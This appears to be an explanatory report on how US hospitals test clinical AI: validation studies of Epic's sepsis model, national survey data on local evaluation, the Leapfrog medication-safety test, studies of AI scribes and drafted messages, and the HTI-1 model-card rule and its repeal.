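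An earlier cutoff also leaves any model with less data, which could lower its AUC even if it doesn't use doctors' orders. To check, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. This model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less data could therefore account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC. The rest is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that Epic's model relied on clinicians' judgment, as recorded in their orders.

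Michigan Medicine treats many very sick patients, and the model may have done better elsewhere. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network. It performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and a later review lists their study among those that found it performed poorly.

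### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' records.

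Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis at each site.

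| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers measured it against the moment clinicians first seemed to suspect sepsis. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to what outsiders found.

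The sites still differ enough that a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would get very different results from one that used Michigan's 14. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the threshold of 14 caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

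Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Staff did not see the scores, which the researchers evaluated against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. A vendor could therefore report a higher AUC by choosing a different definition, without changing the model.

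The mix of patients has a similar effect. About 68% of those encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and most such patients are fairly easy to score lower than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 came from hospitalized patients, so the difference between it and the overall 0.89 can't be credited entirely to a better model.

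The new version's performance held up better before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, its AUC did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so some of the model's most accurate scores may still come after a clinician has begun to investigate.

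*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) questioned how most of these studies calculate an AUC. The researchers tested the version without retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The usual method gives each hospitalization a single score. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. It also favors the model because patients without sepsis mostly went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The AUC by this method was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

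They then checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it fires, to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could block a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues found higher AUCs for individual predictions, 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, but their hospitals had retrained the model and they calculated the AUC differently. None of the three studies measured whether the new version improves patients' outcomes.

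### Who could run these tests

Most of the people who tested the model worked at large academic health systems that were Epic customers. MetroHealth in Cleveland is a safety-net hospital, but it has its own informatics research center. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers wrote database queries to extract the scores and identify sepsis, then checked the queries against 35 patient records. The four systems in the 2026 study did not share patient data, so each had to run the analysis on its own records. A small hospital is unlikely to have staff who can do this work. Researchers also need to be free to publish, which depends partly on their hospital's contract with Epic.

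Epic denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that a customer website had information on accuracy and training. Patients and researchers elsewhere did not have this access. The Michigan team complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents." In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*, Singh argued that it is hard to know how far to trust a model's confidential information sheet without an independent evaluation.

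The outside testers did not have full information about the model. Epic built the first version with data from three organizations, which Kamran and colleagues describe as anonymous. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's internal results on the second version.

An editorial that accompanied the 2021 study warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers to local external validation." The second version is more complex than the first, but several groups have still tested it, because a tester mainly needs the scores and the patients' outcomes. If retraining gives each hospital its own variant, however, a study at Emory is weaker evidence about how the model performs in Boston, and having hundreds of hospitals on one model loses some of its advantage. The hospital's staff have also helped to build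 the variant they are testing, so they are no longer complete outsiders.

The first version of the model was in use for about three years before the Michigan results came out. Currey and Tarabichi published a test of the second version from MetroHealth's emergency department in 2025, but the first multicenter study didn't appear until February 2026, more than three years after that version's release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version to predict sepsis in real time.

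Hospitals have also been slow to give up the old version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. The work of switching may be part of the reason. Mass General Brigham had to match the new version's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past encounters. A hospital without the staff to find out that the old version performs badly may also lack the staff to set up the new one.

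## How often hospitals test the AI in their records

Most of the published tests of Epic's sepsis model came from large academic health systems, which few American hospitals resemble. National surveys provide less detailed information about the rest. In 2024, about two-thirds of the hospitals that used predictive models reported checking most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, and a little over half reported checking them for bias.

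### What the hospitals were answering

The figures come from an annual information technology survey that the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, sends to the chief executive of every US hospital. ONC has paid for the survey and analyzes the answers. The person who knows most about the hospital's systems, usually the chief information officer, fills it in.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the question on testing. Hospitals gave the share of their models that "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", choosing from all, most, some, few, none and don't know. They answered separately for accuracy, bias (for example, whether false alarms are more common among patients of one race) and monitoring after staff started using the model.

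This wording doesn't specify who evaluated the models. A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" if its EHR vendor had run every test on the hospital's data. It could also count a quick look at 50 charts the same as a study of 200,000 encounters. The AHA did not ask what the tests found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result. A hospital that kept using the old version of Epic's sepsis model after the Michigan study could still have reported evaluating it. The survey therefore measures local evaluation, only some of which is independent of the vendor.

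Paige Nong and colleagues published the first national results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using answers from 2023. MedTech Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models integrated with their EHR. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from their EHR vendor, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

Chang and colleagues compared the 2023 answers with those from 2024:

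| Hospitals with predictive models in the EHR | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested only some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested only some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored most or all models after deployment | not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed. The improvement came from hospitals that already tested some of their models and now reported testing most of them.

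Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey and got slightly lower figures of 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. Their sample included hospitals whose models were not integrated with the EHR, and these hospitals probably have less invested in their models. In this sample, 46.7% of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the checks on that many.

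That last figure includes hospitals that tested only some of their models and those whose respondent didn't know, so it doesn't mean that a third of hospitals test nothing. In the data that Chang and colleagues used, 82% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they tested none. For bias, 21% didn't know. These "don't know" answers are not very reassuring, since the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's systems.

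Responsibility for testing is also often shared. Three-quarters of hospitals told the AHA that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter listed four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one would, or each may assume that another has done the work.

### How far to trust the answers

Nobody checked the hospitals' answers, and an information officer who has just bought a model has little reason to report that it wasn't tested. MedTech Dive noted that excitement about AI and concern about bias could have led hospitals to overstate how much they used or evaluated it in the 2023 results.

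In 2024, 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals responded to the survey, or 51.5%. The analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospitals that responded less often, judging by size, ownership, location and similar traits. This corrects for a shortage of small rural hospitals, for example, but not for the possibility that small rural hospitals that test their models are more likely to answer surveys than those that don't. If only 40% of the hospitals that use models but didn't respond tested most of their models for accuracy, the national figure would be about 53% instead of 65.6%.

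The true rates are therefore probably lower than the reported ones. Comparisons between groups of hospitals are somewhat more reliable, as long as each group exaggerates to a similar degree.

### Whether the leading vendor's customers test less

Consolidation may plausibly reduce testing, because a hospital that receives a model with its EHR may assume the vendor has tested it, while a hospital that builds its own has to test it to know whether it works at all. Nong and colleagues found some support for this. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally for accuracy and bias.

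But the customers of the largest EHR vendor reported more testing than other hospitals did. Chang and colleagues don't name the vendor, which is Epic in a later analysis of the same survey series. These are their 2024 figures for hospitals that tested or monitored most or all of their models:

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading vendor's customers | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other vendors' customers | 52% | 45% | 49% |
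| Members of multi-hospital systems | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large hospitals (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small hospitals (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit hospitals | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government hospitals | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Epic's customers tend to be larger than other hospitals, but size cannot explain the 28-point gap in accuracy testing between customers of different vendors, because large and small hospitals differ by only nine points. Belonging to a hospital system matters more, but a rough calculation from the survey's counts suggests it would produce a gap of only about 13 points, even if every independent hospital that uses models were a customer of a vendor other than Epic. Something else about Epic or its customers probably accounts for the rest.

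Money may partly explain why some hospitals test their AI and others don't. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* notes that hospitals with greater resources were more likely to test in 2023. A smaller survey of 182 hospital leaders, conducted in late 2025 by the market research firm Black Book Research, suggests a large difference in spending. Advisory Board (2025) reported that large health systems in the survey planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals, whose budgets are presumably smaller to begin with. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said it was difficult to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance.

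The vendor may also have made testing easier. In 2023, 45% of Epic's customers tested for bias, compared with 42% of other hospitals. A year later, the figures were 64% and 45%. Hospitals don't get much richer or larger in a year, so a better explanation is a change that affected many of Epic's customers at once, such as new test software or new information about the models. A few big hospital systems may also have changed their answers. One central IT department can run the same models at dozens of hospitals, and the survey counts each hospital separately.

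For-profit hospitals show how misleading these comparisons can be. They reported the most testing, and only 25% of those using predictive AI had models from their EHR vendor, compared with 89% of nonprofits. But depending less on their vendor may not be why they test more. The share of for-profit hospitals with models they had built themselves fell from 83% to 43% in a year, while their rate of accuracy testing hardly changed (85% to 83%). Head-office policy at a few large chains may explain their testing better than the source of their models does.

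The two findings about who tests more are also compatible. Among hospitals that used models in 2024, 56% of Epic's customers had built some of their own, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers. A hospital with data scientists can build a model and test the vendor's too. But the survey doesn't separate homegrown models from vendors' models, so a hospital that tested its own five models and didn't test one from Epic would still have tested "most" of them.

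A dominant vendor can make models easy to test and even easier to adopt, so more testing does not always mean fewer untested models in use. About 90% of Epic's customers used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Combined with the testing rates, these shares imply that about 32% of Epic's customers and 28% of other hospitals used models without reporting that they had tested most of them for bias. For accuracy, the figures were 18% for Epic's customers and 24% for other hospitals.

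The surveys give little support to the claim that hospitals on a dominant platform test AI less. They can't show whether hospitals would test more in a less concentrated market, because every hospital surveyed bought its software in the same concentrated market.

### Testing with the vendor's own software

In 2024, Epic released Seismometer, a free, open-source package for evaluating models. A hospital gives it a table of the model's scores, the patients' outcomes and details such as age and sex. Seismometer calculates measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value at different thresholds and compares groups of patients. This saves the hospital from writing the analysis itself, which is much of the work that kept smaller hospitals from testing. The package can't account for much of the testing that hospitals reported in the 2024 survey, which ran from April to September of that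 year, but it could account for more in later surveys.

A hospital that uses Seismometer keeps considerable independence. It uses its own data, its staff choose the outcome and the threshold, and anyone can check the calculations in the code. The software can also evaluate models from other companies.

Hospitals still depend on the vendor for choices that look technical. Tests of Epic's revised sepsis model showed that the same scores can look much better or worse depending on how the tester defines sepsis and whether each score or each hospital stay counts as one prediction. A busy hospital will probably accept the default definitions and summaries in its test software, so a vendor that sets them can influence the results without falsifying anything. An outside group could reduce this problem by publishing its own settings for hospitals to use with the same software. The hospital also has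 to be willing to act on a bad result, and to publish it if others are to benefit.

Hospitals publish some of these tests. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected external validations of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A meta-analysis needs several studies of comparable products, which are easier to get when many hospitals run the same software.

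### A test that outsiders wrote

Hospitals already use an outside test on another part of the EHR. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, asks hospitals to check whether their ordering software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital designed the test, and hospitals run it on the EHR their staff use.

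Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe the steps:

1. The hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its EHR as if it had admitted them.
2. A clinician orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic, and almost all come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.
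3. The clinician records whether the EHR warns about the order, blocks it or lets it through.
4. The hospital reports the responses to Leapfrog and immediately receives a score, which is the percentage that were correct.

Hospitals record their own results, so the designers added safeguards against cheating. Some of the orders are harmless, and a hospital is disqualified if it reports too many warnings on those or takes more than six hours. Fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified on either ground each year, and most finish in two or three hours.

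The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, and the average score rose as well:

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as a drug that is unsafe given a laboratory result | 29.6% | 46.1% |

After a decade, the average EHR still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in the test. Hospitals volunteer for the test, and those that do are probably more interested in safety than the rest, so the national average may have been worse.

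Hospitals that used the largest vendor had the highest average score, 67.4%, but those that used the second-largest averaged only 54.5%, close to the bottom. A large market share therefore does not guarantee safety. The researchers' data agreement prevented them from naming the vendors, so a hospital shopping for an EHR could not use these results to choose one.

Differences between vendors explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score, and hospitals on the same system could get very different results. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from 30% to 97% among 112 hospitals. Much therefore depends on how each hospital sets up and maintains its software, which a laboratory test of the vendor's product would miss.

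The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) gives the current standard. A hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer, and its system must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass even if its system misses 40% of these errors.

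Publishing the results seems to help hospitals improve. AHRQ PSNet's *Association of hospital public quality reporting with electronic health record medication safety* (2021) reports that hospitals in a study by Jay Holmgren and David Bates scored 59.3% on average at the start and improved more after negative feedback. But Leapfrog may be losing its ability to press hospitals into taking part. After a federal court in Florida ruled in a case about five hospitals, Leapfrog stopped giving safety grades to 450 hospitals that had not completed its recent surveys. Leapfrog is appealing the ruling.

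A similar test would be harder to write for some AI tools than for others. An invented patient works well for testing a drug order that conflicts with an allergy, because the right answer is known. It can't show how well a sepsis model predicts real infections, because whoever writes the case also decides who gets sick. AI scribes are better suited to this kind of test, since actors could perform the same scripted visits at every hospital and reviewers could compare each draft note with the script. The test would have to run in the hospital's own EHR to catch errors that arise when the scribe uses information from the chart.

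### Generative tools spread faster than the tests

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the AHA's 2025 survey, which drew usable answers from 2,203 hospitals. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. The share using generative AI integrated with the EHR was 61%, nearly double the 31.5% reported a year earlier. Scribes were the most common use of any kind of AI, at 73% of hospitals.

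Hospitals rely less on their EHR vendor for generative AI than for predictive models. Of the hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their EHR vendor. The source varies by task. Among hospitals that used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, 77% relied only on their EHR vendor, as did 67% of those that used it for discharge summaries. Both tasks take place inside the record. Patient chatbots need less information from the chart, and 83% of hospitals that used them relied only on other sources.

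The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included separate questions on whether hospitals had tested their generative tools. Richwine and colleagues reported which tools hospitals used and where those tools came from, but did not report the answers on testing. The form's example of accuracy for generative AI is "usefulness of generated text", but a doctor can find a note useful even though it contains a wrong dose. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the testing questions in its next survey and added AI agents, which complete tasks on their own, to its questions on use.

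Using the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues found that 48.8% of Epic's customers already had a generative AI tool in their EHR, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's and 14.3% of Meditech's. Generative AI was already in use at 61.1% of hospitals that did one of the three checks on most of their predictive models, but at only 40.2% of those that did all three. The hospitals that did all three were more likely to be planning to start within a year. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals wanted better evidence first, and that adoption may depend more on a hospital's vendor and budget than on its ability to test.

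### What trials of scribes and drafted messages measure

A randomized trial can separate the effect of an AI scribe from the enthusiasm of the doctors who volunteer to use one. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to use Microsoft's scribe, one from the startup Nabla, or neither for about two months, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Physicians with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without a scribe, while those with Microsoft's showed no clear difference. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which may have reduced the measured effect.

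The trial shows why a hospital should not assume that one scribe will do as well as another, but it leaves most questions about native tools open. Neither product came from an EHR vendor, and Epic did not release its own scribe until February 2026. The main result was also about time, which a scribe could save by leaving things out of the notes. A safety trial would need reviewers to compare the notes with recordings of the visits.

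A fair trial of Epic's scribe against an outside one depends on Epic's cooperation, because Epic largely controls which data the outside scribe can read and which fields it can write to. Suppose both scribes transcribe equally well, but only Epic's can read the medication list and put the finished note straight into the chart. Doctors using the outside scribe would have to copy text across and look up doses themselves. Epic's scribe would win, and the researchers could not tell whether it had better AI or better access. That result would still help a hospital choose between the products as they are today, but it would not show which company's AI makes fewer mistakes. A hospital can't find that out unless both scribes have the same access.

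Studies of other generative tools inside the record also tend to measure both convenience and quality, and a tool can do well on one but poorly on the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management, Patient Safety* describes a study by Small and colleagues of a language model, embedded in the EHR, that summarized patients' hospital stays. Residents made fewer edits to the model's summaries than to those written by physicians. Attending physicians rated the model's summaries as more complete but also more prone to confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the record. A hospital that tracked only the number of edits, as Epic and its customers do for scribe drafts, would have missed the concern about confabulation.

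In 2024, Patricia Garcia and colleagues at Stanford published an early study of AI-drafted messages in *JAMA Network Open*. It followed 162 clinicians who could start their replies to patients from AI drafts in Epic. On average, they used the drafts for about 20% of replies, and they saved no time but reported less burden. The study had no randomized control group. Because it was designed to measure workload, it can't show how often a wrong draft reached a patient. This gap matters more now that 42% of hospitals use AI for these messages, mostly with no second product for comparison.

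### Laboratories that would test for everyone

Small hospitals could rely on outside tests if a trustworthy body ran them. In early 2024, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would use data from many kinds of patients to evaluate health AI tools and publish the results. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, promoted the idea. Its membership raised a question about independence, since large health systems also build AI tools and technology companies sell them.

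In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on how hospitals should use and manage AI responsibly, with a voluntary certification to follow. The guidance could encourage more local evaluation, but it doesn't replace a laboratory's measurement of how often a particular AI scribe or sepsis model is wrong.

Laboratories would be most useful for questions whose answers are the same at every hospital, such as whether a scribe confuses similar drug names. They would be less useful for predicting how many false alerts a model will raise at a particular hospital, because that depends on the hospital's patients and how it sets up the software. They would also find third-party tools easier to test than native ones. A laboratory can obtain an outside company's scribe and run it on recorded visits, but to test a native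 tool, it needs the vendor or one of the vendor's customers to give it access to a working copy of the EHR.

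## What vendors must disclose about their AI tools

Before a hospital can test a predictive model properly, it needs to know what the model predicts, whose records it was trained on and who has tested it already. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required EHR vendors to give their customers this information about the predictive tools they supply. ONC has repealed that requirement effective December 28, 2026, and vendors must comply until then.

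ONC published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. It applies to certified software, which more than 96% of hospitals use, according to the National Law Review. For each predictive tool, the vendor has to provide 31 facts called source attributes. The list is often called a model card, and people compare it to the nutrition label on food. The vendor also has to analyze the tool's risks, reduce any it finds, and control how it acquires and uses data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for vendors, lists eight qualities to analyze, including validity, fairness, safety and privacy.

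The rule covers any software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to support decisions, for example by making a prediction or recommendation. A sepsis model clearly qualifies, and so could a generative tool that suggests treatments. It is less clear whether an AI scribe that only drafts notes qualifies. ONC let vendors decide such cases and did not review their decisions.

### What a hospital could check

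The 31 attributes fall into nine groups. Vendors could mark 11 of the attributes "not available."

| Group | Attributes | A question they help answer | Can be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | Who paid for the tool, and what exactly does it predict? | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Is it meant for patients like ours? | 0 |
| Warnings | 2 | When should we not use it? | 0 |
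| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whose records was it trained on, and does it use race or age? | 0 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | What did the developer do about bias? | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it on other data, and where? | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | How accurate was it, and did patients benefit? | 3 |
| Monitoring | 4 | Does anyone check that it still works? | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often does the developer revise or correct it? | 2 |

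Even the most basic entries can reveal a serious problem. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) cited a 2019 study of software that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how sick the patient was. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the software underestimated their needs. A hospital that read "predicted cost" on a model card would at least have had a reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

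The card is less useful for finding faults like those of Epic's first sepsis model. No attribute specifically requires the developer to explain how it defined the event the model predicts, so a card for that model could comply without mentioning that Epic used billing codes to define sepsis. The card has to show whether a model uses certain personal characteristics, such as race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances, but it doesn't have to list every input, so a vendor could leave out doctors' antibiotic orders, which Epic's model used. The rule doesn't specify which accuracy measure to report, so a vendor could choose the most flattering one.

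The 11 optional attributes covered most of what an independent test would show. They included all the details of external validation, the tool's accuracy and fairness on outside data and on the hospital's own data, and any studies of whether patients did better. A vendor could leave all of these out and stay certified, but it had to state that the information was missing, which could prompt a hospital to run its own test or wait for someone else's. The vendor also had to name on the card who conducted any outside test, so a hospital could tell a university's study from one by the vendor.

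The software also had to let hospitals add their own test results and extra attributes to the card, so a committee could keep the vendor's original description next to the hospital's later findings.

### Who could see the cards, and who checked them

Vendors had to show the cards only to a "limited set of identified users" chosen by the hospital. The rule gave patients, researchers elsewhere and hospitals considering a purchase no right to see them. Vendors also had to disclose their risk management publicly, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, but ONC's guide describes what they had to disclose as summary information.

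Nobody outside the vendor had to check a card's accuracy before the software was certified. The vendor attested that its software met the requirements, and the certification body confirmed that the vendor had made the attestation. A vendor could still get into trouble later for a false card, but only if someone discovered that it was false. The California letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims the developer made to hospitals about its products.

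### What disclosure of funding is for

The case of Practice Fusion shows why a hospital might want to know who paid for a tool. In 2016 the company, which supplied an EHR to doctors' offices, took nearly $1 million from a maker of opioid painkillers in return for an alert about patients' pain. The opioid maker wanted the alert to increase prescriptions of its drugs. According to the US Justice Department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind such alerts, decide when they would appear and in some cases write the text. The alert looked like neutral medical advice to doctors using the software.

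Practice Fusion's alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. The company admitted taking kickbacks from Purdue Pharma and agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Purdue's guilty plea later that year also covered the kickbacks.

Only a federal investigation exposed the arrangement. Prosecutors in Vermont first asked Practice Fusion in 2017 for documents about how it had obtained certification for its software, and later widened their demands to cover possible kickbacks. Unlike a doctor who disliked the alert, they could compel the company to hand over contracts and emails. Testing the alert for accuracy might not have exposed the payment either, because an alert can appear for exactly the intended patients and still give advice that a drug company paid for.

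A disclosure rule alone would not have prevented the Practice Fusion alert. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a set of slides from before HTI-1, lists the funding source among the facts that certified software had to let users review for conventional, rule-based alerts. This requirement was in force when the alert ran. A company hiding an illegal payment is unlikely to disclose it. But disclosure can expose conflicts of interest that are legal, and a false entry gives customers and prosecutors a specific statement to use against the vendor.

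The repeal may also affect these older disclosures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the paragraphs ONC is removing. In the 2024 text, those paragraphs cover the source attributes of both rule-based alerts and predictive models. If ONC removes them in full, vendors will no longer have to provide a funding field for an alert like Practice Fusion's.

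### Tools from other companies

An EHR vendor must complete a card only for the tools it supplies as part of its certified product. These include another company's tool if the vendor takes responsibility for it and offers it to customers. The vendor does not have to complete a card for a third-party tool that a hospital buys separately, even if the tool uses EHR data and shows its results on the EHR screen. For such a tool, the EHR software only has to provide fields that the hospital can fill in and let the hospital activate the tool.

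Two sepsis scores could therefore appear side by side, one with 31 attributes and the other with an empty form. When ONC proposed the repeal, it reported EHR vendors' complaint that it was "unacceptable" for other technology companies making similar tools to escape the same oversight.

They had a point, because a bad prediction is equally dangerous to patients whoever sells the tool. But ONC's certification rules don't directly cover companies that make only AI tools. ONC could have required EHR vendors to collect cards from every company that connects to their systems, but that would have let a dominant vendor demand technical details from its competitors and delay any competitor that didn't provide them.

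The rule also had an unexpected benefit for hospitals as EHR vendors replaced third-party tools with their own. A hospital that switched from a startup's predictive model to its EHR vendor's received a model card with the new one. Once the repeal takes effect, hospitals that make this switch will no longer gain a right to more information.

### Whether anyone used the cards

There is very little evidence about how complete or useful the mandatory cards were. Research from before the rule suggests that vendors' voluntary documents left out a lot. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 Epic models with published guidelines on what developers should report, and found that the typical document covered less than half of the applicable items. Those omissions are a reason to think a mandatory list might help, but the study doesn't show whether HTI-1's list did.

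ONC originally expected clinicians to be interested in the cards. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to tell hospital leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" When ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, it argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It also said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened an attribute.

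That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and a record of who opened a card would normally stay inside a hospital's own system. Unless someone collects and publishes those records, there will be no public evidence of use, however many people read the cards. Hospitals could also restrict access to a small group, so many clinicians may never have been able to open one.

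The California letter offers evidence that hospitals wanted the information. In August 2022, the attorney general's office began asking hospitals about bias in their software. Many said that important details were proprietary and that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The letter also cites a survey of more than 150 members of the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% rated transparency as important. The respondents included technology companies and academics, and coalition members probably care more about transparency than most people do. Neither source shows that a hospital rejected or fixed a tool because of something on a card.

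The national surveys also don't show whether the rule worked. Epic's customers reported much more bias testing in 2024 than in 2023, but the cards were not yet mandatory, so the increase is not good evidence of the rule's effect, even if some vendors released cards early.

### The repeal

ONC released HTI-5, the final rule that ends the requirement, on October 26, 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives December 28 as the effective date, except for three amendments that start on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, confirms that the December date applies to both the model cards and the risk management requirement.

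ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven. In the final rule, it removed 14 and revised seven. The decision support criterion is among those revised, so it remains but no longer requires model cards. ONC also put off decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC was evidently willing to drop parts of its proposal, but it kept the repeal of the model card requirement even though a large majority of the comments on that part opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic.

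The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed several changes in the final rule while it was still studying the details. Its statement does not mention model cards.

ONC gave three main reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance was costly and discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms belonged under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

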